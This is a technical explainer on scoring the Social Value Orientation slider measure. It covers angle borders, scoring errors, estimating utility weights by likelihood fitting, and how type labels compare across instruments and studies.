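Murphy and colleagues put each border halfway between the nearest scores of two neighbouring types:

- altruistic and prosocial: (61.39 + 52.91) / 2 = 57.15°
- prosocial and individualistic: (37.09 + 7.82) / 2 = 22.45°
- individualistic and competitive: (−7.82 − 16.26) / 2 = −12.04°

They advise against converting angles to types unless a study needs them, for example to compare its results with older work.

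The ring's borders are at 67.5, 22.5 and −22.5 degrees instead, because on the ring everything except the agent's favourite point cancels out. The slider has only four corner allocations, and they don't cancel. Someone who always picks an end and has a consistent ranking gets their favourite allocation in three items, their second choice in two and their third in one. Each mean is therefore half the favourite, a third of the second choice and a sixth of the third. For the altruist, the mean for self is

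50/2 + 85/3 + 100/6 = 70,

although the altruist's favourite allocation pays them only 50. The second and third choices bring the types' scores closer together than on the ring. The border at 22.45 degrees almost matches the ring's 22.5, but this is a coincidence.

The competitive type is particularly easy to miss. Competitors and individualists answer differently only in items 1 and 2, and individualists have no preference in item 1. A competitor who gives the other person 85 in item 1, perhaps because it doesn't reduce their own payoff, scores 0 degrees and is classified as an individualist.

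*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that the slider classifies random answers as some types more often than others, and the borders also help explain why. Random answers average out near the middle of each line, and answering every item in the middle gives 22.6 degrees, which is close to the border between individualists and prosocials. Random respondents are therefore split roughly evenly between those two types, and very few count as altruists or competitors.

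### Common scoring mistakes

The most damaging mistake is forgetting to subtract 50, because the results still look reasonable. The example respondent's angle becomes 40.7 degrees instead of 33.2, a perfect individualist who gives 85 in item 1 gets 31.1, and a perfect competitor gets 23.1. Every possible set of answers then gives an angle between 23.1 and 51.1 degrees, so the whole sample counts as prosocial. If a sample has no individualists, the researcher should check this step first.

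The number to subtract changes with the size of the payoffs. Crosetto and colleagues' software can shrink the amounts so that researchers can afford to pay them, and the formula then subtracts 50 times the scale, or 25 when payoffs are halved. Subtracting 50 from halved payoffs makes both differences negative for the example respondent, and their ratio gives an angle of about 60 degrees, which misclassifies the respondent, who is prosocial, as an altruist.

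Using the ring's borders removes two of the types, because slider scores range only from −16.26 to 61.39 degrees and those types require a score below −22.5 or above 67.5. Anyone programming the correct borders can copy them from the appendix of Crosetto and colleagues' manual, since the main text prints some of the inequality signs the wrong way round.

Computing an angle for each item and averaging the six gives 34.9 degrees instead of 33.2 in the example, and 60 instead of 61.39 for a perfect altruist. The error is small enough to go unnoticed, but the scores can't be compared accurately with the published borders or other studies. Averaging the six ratios before taking the arctangent is worse, because an altruist who takes 50 in item 3 has a ratio with zero in the denominator.

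Nobody can score 90 or −45 degrees on the slider, although both are directions in the payoff plane. A researcher who divides the angle by 90 to get a scale from 0 to 1 gives a perfect altruist 0.68, and one who requires a score of 90 to classify someone as an altruist will find none. In de Matos Fernandes and colleagues' panel, scores ran from −16.1 to 61.4 degrees, almost exactly the possible range. Crosetto and colleagues' software reports the tangent of the angle as the weight, so the same compression affects it. A perfect altruist gets a weight of 1.83, but their true weight has no finite value.

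## Turning the angle into a weight

A linear agent's utility rises fastest in the direction arctan(w), so the tangent of that angle is w. The SVO slider angle is instead an average over six particular lines, and it can be far from arctan(w) even when the agent makes no mistakes. Crosetto and colleagues' software nevertheless takes the tangent of the slider angle as w. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* points out that the slider angle also differs from the angle Liebrand introduced with the ring.

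### The seven scores of a linear agent

Both payoffs change at a constant rate along each slider line, so a linear agent's utility does too, and the agent always chooses one end. It switches ends when w passes the number of points it gives up per point the other gains. In Murphy and colleagues' published items, the switch points are −0.43 for item 2, 0 for item 1, 0.41 for item 4, 0.43 for item 6, 1 for item 5 and 2.33 for item 3.

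These six points divide the possible weights into seven ranges. All the weights within a range give the same six answers and so the same score. The rest of the table is calculated from the published items.

| Range of w | Item that flips from the row above | Mean for self − 50 | Mean for other − 50 | Slider angle | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.43 | | 40.0 | −11.7 | −16.26° | −0.29 |
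| −0.43 to 0 | 2 | 42.5 | −5.8 | −7.82° | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 1 | 42.5 | 5.8 | 7.82° | 0.14 |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 4 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 28.61° | 0.55 |
| 0.43 to 1 | 6 | 34.2 | 25.8 | 37.09° | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 5 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 52.91° | 1.32 |
| above 2.33 | 3 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 61.39° | 1.83 |

In three of the seven rows, the tangent is outside the range of weights that produce the score. For example, a score of 61.39 degrees has a tangent of 1.83, but only agents with weights above 2.33 get that score. In the other four rows, the tangent is inside the range, but the score fits every other weight in the range equally well. A score of 37.09 degrees, for example, has a tangent of 0.76 but fits any weight from 0.43 to 1.

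The slider's fine resolution, which is often why researchers choose it, doesn't help with linear agents. Linear agents with weights of 0.45 and 0.75 give identical answers on the slider, and the ring can't distinguish them either. A linear agent with the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' data, 7.82 degrees, could have any weight between 0 and 0.41.

### The same borders in units of w

The tangent of the angle estimates the weight w better on the ring, where the only error comes from rounding the angle to the nearest 15 degrees. As w goes from 0 to 1, the ring score takes four values. The slider score takes three, one of which occurs only when w is between 0.41 and 0.43. MacCoun and Polcz describe the slider as compressing preferences in the payoff plane. For example, an agent with a weight of 5 has a direction of 79 degrees but a slider score of 61.

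The borders between types are easier to compare across instruments when they are all expressed as values of w. On the slider, the border between individualists and prosocials is at 22.45 degrees, which corresponds to w = 0.41 for a linear agent. At that weight, the agent's choice on item 4 flips and its angle jumps from 7.82 to 28.61 degrees. The other slider borders can be converted to weights in the same way.

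| Border | Triple dominance | Ring | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| competitive and individualistic | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.43 |
| individualistic and prosocial | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| prosocial and altruistic | none | 2.41 | 2.33 |

Taking the tangent of the slider's borders would give −0.21, 0.41 and 1.55. Only the middle one is right.

All three instruments therefore separate individualists from prosocials at nearly the same weight. They should classify almost every linear agent the same way, except those with weights between 0.30 and 0.41 and a few near the other borders. In Murphy and colleagues' study, however, the ring and the slider gave a person the same type only 75% of the time, and the triple dominance measure agreed with the ring 67% of the time. The borders of the ring and the slider nearly coincide, so most of their disagreement must come from careless answers, preferences that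 changed between sessions, or preferences that aren't linear.

### Where other angles come from

An error-free linear agent can score between the seven values only if its weight is exactly at a switch point, where it is indifferent among all the options on one item's line. No two items share a switch point, so such an agent gives at most one answer away from the ends of the lines. Counting those answers is a quick test of linearity. The respondent who scored 33.2 degrees gave three such answers, choosing (63, 68), (81, 69) and (89, 76) in items 4, 5 and 6, so an error-free linear agent could not have produced this score.

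Scores like this are common. The median among the paid deciders in Greiff and colleagues' experiment was 11.4 degrees, between the third and fourth values.

One cause is a concern for equality. Someone who wants to help people who have less than they do, but not people who have more, stops where the payoffs are equal, at (64.6, 64.6) in item 4 and (75, 75) in item 5.

Curved utility is another. If each extra point matters less to a person the more points there already are, the best place on a line can be anywhere. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, fitted a standard curved form called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

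U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is a linear agent with w = (1 − a)/a. When ρ is below 1, the most the person would pay to give the other a point is (1 − a)/a × (own/other)^(1 − ρ), which depends on who has more. Andreoni and Miller estimated a and ρ for three groups of people whose choices only roughly matched a simple type. Putting their estimates into the formula gives these weights:

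| Group | a | ρ | w with twice the other's payoff | w with equal payoffs | w with half the other's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Roughly equality-seeking | 0.654 | −0.350 | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Roughly total-maximising | 0.576 | 0.669 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

For the equality-seeking group, "the weight on the other's payoff" could be 0.21 or 1.35, so any single number is misleading.

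Which way utility curves is less clear. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compared 476 utility functions in games with two options and payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. The best function had separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt, and an exponent above 1, which gives large payoffs more than proportional weight. People with that curvature tend to choose the ends of a line of allocations, whereas the curvature Andreoni and Miller found favors the middle. Stanley and colleagues' participants were unpaid students who spent part of the experiment predicting other people's choices, so I would not rely much on the difference. In both studies, many people's choices do not fit a linear utility function with a single weight on the other person's payoff.

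Careless answers also pull the angle towards about 22.6 degrees, the average for random answers on the slider, and so pull its tangent towards 0.42. This makes individualists look more generous than they are and altruists look less generous.

### One weight when ahead and another when behind

The angle reduces twelve payoffs to one number, and different motives can produce the same number. A researcher who wants a weight can instead choose a utility function and estimate its parameters from the individual choices. A useful function lets the weight depend on who has more:

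U = (1 − β) × own + β × other, when the chooser has more

U = (1 − α) × own + α × other, when the chooser has less

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) uses this function, which builds on earlier models by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. The function is piecewise linear, with a possible bend where the two payoffs are equal. The two weights in each formula add to 1, so both formulas give (85, 85) a utility of 85. If we instead used own + w × other with a different w on each side, utility would jump where the payoffs are equal.

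Dividing the weight on the other's payoff by the weight on one's own gives w again. When ahead it is β/(1 − β), and when behind it is α/(1 − α), so a β of 0.25 means w = 0.33 and a β of 0.5 means w = 1. The function includes several motives as special cases:

- If α and β are equal, the agent is linear.
- If β is positive and α is negative, the agent dislikes inequality in both directions.
- If both are negative, the agent is spiteful.

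Bruhin and colleagues estimated these weights from the choices of 160 students in Zurich. For the group as a whole, β, the weight when ahead, was 0.26 in the first session and 0.25 three months later. α, the weight when behind, was 0.08 in the first session and 0.10 in the second. At these weights, the average student would pay about 33 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead, and about 10 cents when behind.

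Someone with exactly these weights would score 7.82 degrees on the slider, as a selfish person would. Outside items 1 and 2, helping means giving up at least 0.41 points for each point the other person gains, which is more than this person would sacrifice. The slider's primary items also miss negative weights that apply when the respondent is behind. Respondents can fall behind in these items only by giving up points of their own, so people who resent being behind and people who don't care both refuse.

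### Fitting the weights to single choices

People make mistakes, so the model also needs a rule for how often someone picks the option they like less. The usual choice is the logit rule. For options A and B,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (U(A) − U(B)))).

The parameter λ measures how sensitive choices are to differences in utility. When λ is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when λ is very large, they almost always choose the one with higher utility. In between, they make more mistakes when the options are close in utility. Economists call this a random utility model because the choice rule follows from adding a random error to each option's utility.

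The likelihood of a set of choices is the product of the probabilities of the options the person actually chose:

L(α, β, λ) = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2) × … × P(choice n)

The estimates are the values of α, β and λ that maximise L. Software usually maximises the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum. If an item has more than two options, the probability of choosing an option is its exp(λU) divided by the sum of exp(λU) over all the options.

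Suppose someone makes five choices between keeping (100, 50) and giving up some points to raise the other's payoff from 50 to 70. They stay ahead in every option, so only the weight when ahead matters. I use own + w × other here because it gives the same answer with simpler arithmetic. Giving is then better by 20w minus the number of points given up.

| Alternative to (100, 50) | Cost per point given | Choice | P(give) if w = 0.40 | P(give) if w = 0.61 |
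|---|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 70) | 0.1 | give | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| (94, 70) | 0.3 | give | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| (90, 70) | 0.5 | keep | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| (86, 70) | 0.7 | give | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| (82, 70) | 0.9 | keep | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The person refused to give up 0.5 per point and then agreed to give up 0.7, so no weight fits all five choices and we can't read off a range. Both columns of probabilities use a λ of 0.27. With w = 0.40, the likelihood is 0.84 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.16 × 0.94, or about 0.05. With w = 0.61, it is about 0.09, and no other combination of w and λ gives a higher likelihood. The estimate is therefore w = 0.61, which corresponds to a β of 0.61/1.61, or 0.38.

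The fit also shows that five choices give only an imprecise estimate of w. The standard error is about 0.21, so anything from 0.2 to 1.0 is plausible. Calculating w as the tangent of the angle gives no measure of this uncertainty.

The same method works on slider answers. If the agent is linear and its mistakes follow the logit rule, the likelihood depends on the answers only through the total for self and the total for the other, the same totals the angle formula uses. These totals therefore contain all the information about w in the answers, and the error comes from converting them with an arctangent and then a tangent. For the respondent who scored 33.2 degrees, a fit that treats each item as a choice among nine options gives a weight of 0.63, with a standard error of 0.19. The tangent, 0.66, is close in this case. But the fit treats the respondent's three intermediate answers as mistakes,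 when they may reflect a taste for compromise.

Fitting can't give a precise weight when the choices are consistent with a wide range of weights. If someone always chooses the endpoint that a person with a weight of 0.7 would choose, every weight between 0.43 and 1 fits perfectly as λ grows, and the software may report an arbitrary value with a huge standard error. More questions with different costs would help. Without them, the researcher can report the range or estimate many people's weights together.

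The same rule can be used more simply to match people to types. MacCoun and Polcz fixed the sensitivity, which they call clarity, and assigned each person in Murphy and colleagues' data to the type that best predicted their choices. On the slider, 34% matched MaxOwn, the same share as with the angle. The share matching MaxJoint fell from 64% to 61%, and the remaining 5% best matched a type that minimises the difference between payoffs.

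### Choice tasks built for estimating weights

A good task for this purpose varies how much the chooser must give up to help the other person, both when the chooser is ahead and when they are behind. Andreoni and Miller varied this amount by having 176 students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to each person. In one problem, a student divided 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on, so the student gave up half a point for each point the other person received. Every student faced eight such problems, in which they gave up between 0.33 and 3 points per point given, and the last group of 34 also faced problems where this amount was 0.25 and 4.

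A linear agent passes every token when it would give up fewer than w points for each point the other person gains, and none when it would give up more. Forty students kept everything, and eleven gave all the tokens to whoever got more points from them, as an agent with a weight of 1 would. These 51 students, or 29%, exactly matched one of the two linear types that the paper tested for. Another 25 always made the payoffs equal, which no linear agent does. Even so, only three of the 176 students made seriously contradictory choices.

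The students who kept everything did not necessarily have a weight of zero. Most of them never faced a cost of giving below 0.33, so any weight under 0.33 would have led to the same choices. Downward-sloping budgets also can't detect negative weights, because lowering the other person's payoff always raises one's own. The last group therefore got five more problems, in which the division of tokens was fixed and they chose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of the 34 chose less than the maximum at least once, which lowered both people's payoffs. They mostly did so when the other person was getting more.

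Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, proposed a shorter task, the equality equivalence test. It has two lists of choices, and one option is always an equal split. In his experiment this was €10 each. In the first list, the alternative gives the other person €13, and in the second it gives them €7. The chooser's own payoff in the alternative rises from €8 to €12 down each list, so a consistent person switches away from the equal split at most once. The row where they switch puts a range on each weight:

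| First alternative taken, behind | w when behind | First alternative taken, ahead | w when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 13) | above 0.67 | (8, 7) | below −0.67 |
| (9, 13) | 0.33 to 0.67 | (9, 7) | −0.67 to −0.33 |
| (10, 13) | 0 to 0.33 | (10, 7) | −0.33 to 0 |
| (11, 13) | −0.33 to 0 | (11, 7) | 0 to 0.33 |
| (12, 13) | −0.67 to −0.33 | (12, 7) | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| none | below −0.67 | none | above 0.67 |

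For example, someone who turns down (8, 13) but takes (9, 13) will pay €1, but not €2, to give the other €3. The signs of the weights don't depend on utility being piecewise linear, but their sizes do. Of the 96 people who made choices, 92 were consistent, and 95% of those were at least as generous when ahead as when behind. For nearly half, both weights were between −0.33 and 0.33. Smaller steps in the chooser's payoff, or a larger gap between the other's payoff and the equal split, would show which of these people were selfish.

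Bruhin and colleagues' task is longer and gives more precise estimates. It has 39 choices between two payoff pairs, in three sets of 13. The chooser always gets less than the other person in one set and always gets more in another, and in the third each choice has one option of each kind. The cost of changing the other's payoff varies within each set and is often low, which helps to separate selfish people from those with small positive weights. The researchers dropped 14 people who switched back and forth so often that the model couldn't estimate their weights.

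They also found a way to get useful estimates without fitting each person separately. Their finite mixture model assumes that the population contains a few types, each with its own weights and sensitivity. It estimates those values together with each type's share of the population, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out which type each person most likely belongs to. Three types gave the clearest assignment:

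- About half the students were moderately altruistic. They would pay 15 cents to give the other a dollar when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- Some 35 to 40% were strongly altruistic, at 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind.
- About 10% would pay to reduce the other's payoff when behind, and had no clear concern for the other when ahead.

The paper says the last group would pay 78 cents to take away a dollar. By its own conversion, this would require an α of about −3.5, but the task can only identify values from −3 to 1, so the sign is safer to rely on than the amount.

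No purely selfish type appeared in the Zurich task, although 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students behaved perfectly selfishly. The Zurich task's low costs may explain much of the difference. A moderate altruist would have kept every token in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and would score as an individualist on the slider.

Researchers can also pool choices from several tasks if the payoffs are in comparable units, because the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual choices, whichever task they come from. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit one utility function to a battery of 15 instruments that draws on the slider, Kerschbamer's test, Bruhin and colleagues' choices and a 2024 instrument by Mizuno and Shimizu.

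Two-option tasks are worse at detecting curvature than budgets that let people choose any amount, like Andreoni and Miller's. Bruhin and colleagues found no evidence that a CES function fitted their two-option data better than a linear one, but they acknowledge that their task wasn't designed to detect curvature.

### When the angle is enough

The plain slider angle is fine for ranking people, or for testing whether more prosocial people also donate more. Among error-free linear agents, the angle never falls as w rises, so it creates ties but doesn't put anyone in the wrong order. Noise and other motives can still reverse the order of people whose scores are close. Comparing two groups' average angles can also show which group is more generous, provided one group isn't answering more carelessly than the other.

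Modeling a game requires the weight itself, and the angle alone doesn't determine it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a linear agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator only if its weight w on the other player's payoff is above 0.67. Taking the tangent of a 37.09-degree score as w gives 0.76, which predicts cooperation. But an agent with a weight of 0.5 gets the same score and defects. Using the cosine and sine of the slider angle as the weights on one's own and the other's payoff has the same problem, because their ratio is the tangent.

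A model of a game should use fitted weights with their standard errors, preferably estimated from choices with stakes similar to the game's. Kerschbamer recommends matching the amounts in his test to those in the game, because if utility is curved, even the ranking of two people can change with the size of the gap. The weights may also change once the other player has acted. In Bruhin and colleagues' data, the average person who was ahead would pay 33 cents to give the other player a dollar, and as much as 50 cents if the other player had been kind.

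The weights when ahead and behind can matter even more. Suppose someone has the average weights of the strong altruists, 0.86 when ahead and 0.19 when behind. On a continuous slider they would choose (85, 85), (100, 50), (85, 85), (64.6, 64.6), (100, 50) and (85, 85), which gives an angle of 28.6 degrees and a tangent of 0.54. A linear agent with a weight of 0.54 would defect against a cooperator, because cooperating requires a weight of 0.67, and cooperate with a defector, because that requires only 0.25. The strong altruist would cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting would put them ahead, where their weight is 0.86, and defect against a defector, because cooperating would leave them behind, where their weight is only 0.19.

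## What the type labels conceal

A type label reduces the slider angle to one of four categories. Two people with the same label can therefore make opposite choices, and almost identical answers may receive different labels.

### Equality or the largest total

Suppose someone gets 85 points whatever they do and can give another person either 85 or 100. A joint-gain maximiser gives 100, because that makes the total 185 instead of 170. An inequality-averse person gives 85, even though the other person then gets 15 fewer points and nobody gets more. The slider and the triple dominance measure both classify these two people as prosocial.

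The primary slider items hardly separate them, since on the nine-option version their scores can be as close as 37.09 and 37.48 degrees. They give the same answers to items 1, 2, 3 and 6 and differ only in the other two:

| Item | Joint-gain maximiser | Inequality-averse person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50, 100 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| Sum | 150, 150 | 138, 143 |

The joint-gain maximiser finishes 50 points behind the other person in item 4 and 50 ahead in item 5. These gaps cancel when the items are summed, so the score is similar to that of someone who wanted equality. Researchers who kept the individual answers can distinguish the two using item 4, where a joint-gain maximiser chooses an endpoint and an inequality-averse person chooses a point partway along the line.

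Murphy and colleagues designed the nine secondary items to separate the two motives properly. Each line passes through a point where the payoffs are equal, and in six of the items the largest total is at one end:

| Item | Ends of the line | Largest total | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (100, 50) and (70, 100) | 70, 100 | 81.3 each |
| 9 | (100, 70) and (50, 100) | 100, 70 | 81.3 each |
| 10 | (100, 70) and (90, 100) | 90, 100 | 92.5 each |
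| 12 | (50, 100) and (100, 90) | 100, 90 | 91.7 each |
| 14 | (100, 90) and (70, 100) | 100, 90 | 92.5 each |
| 15 | (90, 100) and (100, 50) | 90, 100 | 91.7 each |

The total is largest at the end that is best for the other person in items 7, 10 and 15, and at the end that is best for the chooser in items 9, 12 and 14, so neither selfishness nor generosity alone would lead someone to the largest total every time. In items 8, 11 and 13, the total is the same for every option, so a joint-gain maximiser has no preference among them.

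To score the secondary items, the researcher calculates how far the person's choices are, on average, from the equal splits, and how far they are from the largest totals. The index is

distance from equality / (distance from equality + distance from largest total).

In Crosetto and colleagues' software, the inequality aversion score is 0 for someone who always picks the equal split and 1 for someone who always picks the largest total. The name is confusing because a higher score means less inequality aversion.

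The software computes the index only for people with a prosocial angle, and researchers should do the same. If we measure each distance as a share of the line, someone who always takes the most for themselves scores exactly 0.5 on the six items in the table, which looks like a mixture of the two motives even though the person has neither. A careless respondent who leaves every handle in the middle also gets a misleading score of 0.32, which looks like a moderate taste for equality.

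The index is also a test of the linear model. An error-free linear agent with a prosocial slider score has a weight between 0.41 and 2.33. If its weight is between 0.6 and 1.67, it picks the largest total in all six items and scores 1. At other weights in the prosocial range, it picks the largest total in five items and scores 0.65. A score below 0.5 therefore suggests that a person cares about equality or answered carelessly, and that a single weight describes them poorly.

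Among the 79 people who answered prosocially in Murphy and colleagues' two studies, 54% scored below 0.5, nearer to inequality aversion, and 45% scored above it, nearer to joint-gain maximisation. One person scored exactly 0.5. The most common pattern was joint-gain maximisation, at 29%. The paper also gives a median of 0.571, which is impossible if 54% scored below 0.5, so one of these figures must be wrong. The median is more likely to be the mistake, because Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, found that 45 of 70 prosocial people in a later sample scored below 0.5, though only three scored exactly 0.

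A preference for equal payoffs can also inflate an estimated weight. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of inequality on social value orientation*, gave 65 students the 24 ring items and 64 further choices in which both options had the same gap between the two people's payoffs. The average weight was 0.38 on the ring and 0.22 on the new items. They conclude that the usual instruments may overstate how prosocial people are.

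That conclusion goes a bit too far. In each new item, one option pays the chooser more, the other option pays the other person more, and the gap between their payoffs is the same size in both. The chooser must therefore be ahead in the first option and behind in the second, so helping always means falling behind. Bruhin and colleagues found that people tend to put less weight on the payoff of someone who is ahead of them, which could explain the drop without any general dislike of gaps. Either way, the estimate depended on which gaps the items contained.

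### Competitors who pass for individualists

Every triple dominance item separates competitors from individualists, but only items 1 and 2 of the slider do. In the other four items, the option that puts the chooser furthest ahead of the other person also pays the chooser the most, so both types pick it.

Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, examined how much this matters. They analysed the answers of 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions, who had completed both instruments. The triple dominance measure left 1,349 of them without a type. The other 6,672 divide up as follows:

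| Triple dominance type | Prosocial on slider | Individualistic on slider | Competitive on slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 647 | 13 |
| Individualistic | 606 | 1,546 | 13 |
| Competitive | 215 | 532 | 166 |

The two instruments gave the same type to 69.6% of these people. Of the 913 competitors on the triple dominance measure, 58% were individualists on the slider, 24% were prosocials and only 18% were competitors. But 86% of the slider's competitors were also competitors on the triple dominance measure. A competitive slider score is therefore fairly good evidence of competitiveness, but an individualistic score is weak evidence against it. *Future of nature, our future*, which used the slider in Poland and Sweden, reports only two competitors among 301 people.

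People classified as competitors by the other instrument but not by the slider account for 37% of the disagreements. Most of the other disagreements involve people classified as prosocial by one instrument and individualistic by the other, with roughly equal numbers in each direction.

The shortage of competitive options explains only part of this. In item 1, competitors can reduce the other person's payoff to 15 without lowering their own, which gives an angle of −45 degrees. The triple dominance competitors averaged −1 degree, close to the middle of the line. In item 2, where the lowest possible angle is also −45 degrees, they averaged −13. So even when a strongly competitive option was available, most didn't go all the way to it.

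A different answer to one item can change someone's type. Suppose someone answers items 2 to 6 like a perfect competitor but gives the other person 41 points in item 1 instead of 15. Their angle rises from −16.3 to −10.4 degrees, which classifies them as an individualist. Item 2 isn't very reliable either. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, found that people's answers to it correlated at only 0.26 with their answers two years later.

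Liu and colleagues consider two further explanations. A separate competitive option in every item might encourage people to compete, or a continuous line might discourage people who really are competitive. They think the second matters more. To find out, someone would have to vary the format while keeping the payoffs the same.

The share of competitors on the triple dominance measure ranged from 3.3% in Sweden to 31.0% in South Africa. In South Africa, the two instruments agreed for only 48% of people. Careless answering could have contributed to that figure, and some national samples were small.

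### Whether the difference matters

Liu and colleagues also compared the types on trust and on "social mindfulness", which means leaving other people a choice. In the mindfulness task, a person picks one of several products before someone else does, for example one of three blue baseball caps and an orange one. Taking a blue cap leaves the next person free to choose either colour. The score is the share of such choices. To measure trust, they asked people to estimate how many out of 100 finders would return a lost wallet with $200 in it.

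| Outcome | Instrument | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mindfulness | Triple dominance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Social mindfulness | Slider | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Wallets returned by people in general | Triple dominance | 41 | 37 | 32 |
| Wallets returned by people in general | Slider | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| Wallets returned in own community | Triple dominance | 61 | 58 | 51 |
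| Wallets returned in own community | Slider | 60 | 55 | 51 |

Competitors scored lowest in every row. They scored statistically significantly lower than individualists in every row except the last, where few people were competitors on the slider. On a separate questionnaire about general trust, competitors and individualists didn't differ significantly on either instrument.

These effects are small, with the types accounting for about 5% of the variation in social mindfulness and less than 2% in the wallet estimates. But they suggest that competitors aren't just individualists with a noisier score. Liu and colleagues also combined 19 earlier comparisons from social dilemma games and found that competitors cooperated less than individualists by about a third of a standard deviation. Merging the two types into a "proself" group, usually because there are too few competitors to analyse separately,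 hides this difference and makes the group's average depend on how many competitors it contains.

### What happens at the border

Two people can answer the first five slider items identically, with (85, 85), (100, 50), (85, 85), (76, 36) and (88, 63), and get different labels because they chose neighbouring options in item 6. The one who picks (89, 76) scores 23.1 degrees and is labelled prosocial. The one who picks (91, 72) scores 22.0 degrees and is labelled an individualist, even though both options are closer to the prosocial end of the item than to the individualistic end. The second person has the same label as someone who scores −7.8 degrees, almost 30 degrees away.

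Many people score near the border between the individualistic and prosocial types, which is at 22.45 degrees. The average score in Frei and colleagues' panel of American online workers was 23.9. Between 14% and 22% of that panel changed type from one wave to another, and small movements across the border probably account for some of those changes.

Splitting people into groups also discards information. Splitting a bell-curve score at its average shrinks its correlation with any outcome that rises steadily with the score by about 20%, so a study needs about 57% more people to detect the same relationship. The loss is smaller when the scores form two tight clusters, because there is less variation within each group.

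Liu and colleagues compared how well the slider angle, the slider types and the triple dominance types predicted social mindfulness, general trust and both wallet estimates. The angle gave the best fit for all four outcomes. The triple dominance types did better than the slider types for social mindfulness, but worse for the other three.

A label also discards the ranking of the four idealised allocations. Two of the most common rankings in Murphy and colleagues' study put the prosocial allocation first but have (100, 50) and (50, 100) in opposite orders.

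The difference is even starker within the individualistic label, which covers both people who give the other person 15 points in item 1 and people who give 85, although their own payoff is the same either way. That one answer may predict whether someone will do a harmless favour better than the label does.

### How the weight changes with the other person

The label from an ordinary SVO task describes how people treat a stranger, and they may behave very differently toward someone whose past conduct they know.

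Ackermann and colleagues tested this without deceiving anyone. They first asked 148 people to pick one of the four idealised allocations for themselves and a stranger. The prosocial allocation was picked by 74%, the individualistic by 17%, the altruistic by 5% and the competitive by 4%. None knew that anyone would see their choice, so they had no reason to make a good impression.

Another 148 people then completed the slider once for an unknown person and four more times for people from the first group, each time just after seeing that person's choice. The researchers paid out a random selection of the choices in real money. The last column covers the 117 people who gave consistent answers and understood the other person's choice in every round.

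| What the other person had chosen | Average angle | Share with a prosocial angle |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° | 50% |
| Competitive, (85, 15) | 12.4° | 23% |
| Individualistic, (100, 50) | 17.7° | 31% |
| Prosocial, (85, 85) | 28.7° | 61% |
| Altruistic, (50, 100) | 28.5° | 58% |

The same people were more than twice as likely to be classified as prosocial when they faced a prosocial person as when they faced a competitive one. About 10% didn't change their answers.

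The averages combine people who behaved very differently. One individualist gave the same answers to everyone, while another became generous towards anyone who had been generous. One prosocial person treated kind people like strangers and was harsher only with selfish ones, while another was also more generous to kind ones. In general, people with high angles reacted mostly to selfish choices, by becoming less generous, and people with low angles reacted mostly to kind choices, by becoming more generous. Some of that pattern is probably due to chance, because anyone who happens to score unusually high the first time will tend to score lower later.

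Another possible explanation is that people who dislike unequal totals were evening them out, since the other person's earlier choice also counted towards both people's earnings. Ackermann and colleagues reject this because fully equal totals required answering competitively when facing a competitor, and only one of 38 inequality-averse people did so. The most common score was −7.82 degrees, from people who reduced the competitor's payoff when doing so cost them nothing and otherwise maximized their own.

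However, a moderate dislike of inequality predicts exactly that score. Suppose someone would give up 15 points to close a gap of 50 but not to close a gap of 20. With an unknown stranger, they give up 15 points in item 6 and get a prosocial score. If they are instead paired with a competitor who has already taken 85 points and left them 15, giving up 15 points in item 2 would close a gap of only 20, so they keep the points. In item 1 they can close the gap without giving up any points, so they do. Their score with the competitor is −7.82.

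The responses to prosocial people are better evidence that people were reacting to the other person's character, because evening out the totals can't explain them. Someone who chose (85, 85) left no gap to correct, yet people scored more than 7 degrees higher with that person than with a stranger. People were also no more generous to altruists than to prosocials, although an altruist had left them 50 points ahead.

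Even the motive behind a prosocial score can change depending on the other person. Of the 36 people who were inequality-averse with a stranger, 9 no longer were with a prosocial person, while 16 people who had not been inequality-averse with a stranger became so.

### When types are still useful

The main practical reason to use types is to compare results with older studies, many of which have only triple dominance types. Types are also easier to explain than angles, and researchers can conveniently use a word like "competitive" to tell a language model which orientation to act on. Liu and colleagues recommend the triple dominance measure for categorising people, especially when the contrast between competitors and individualists matters.

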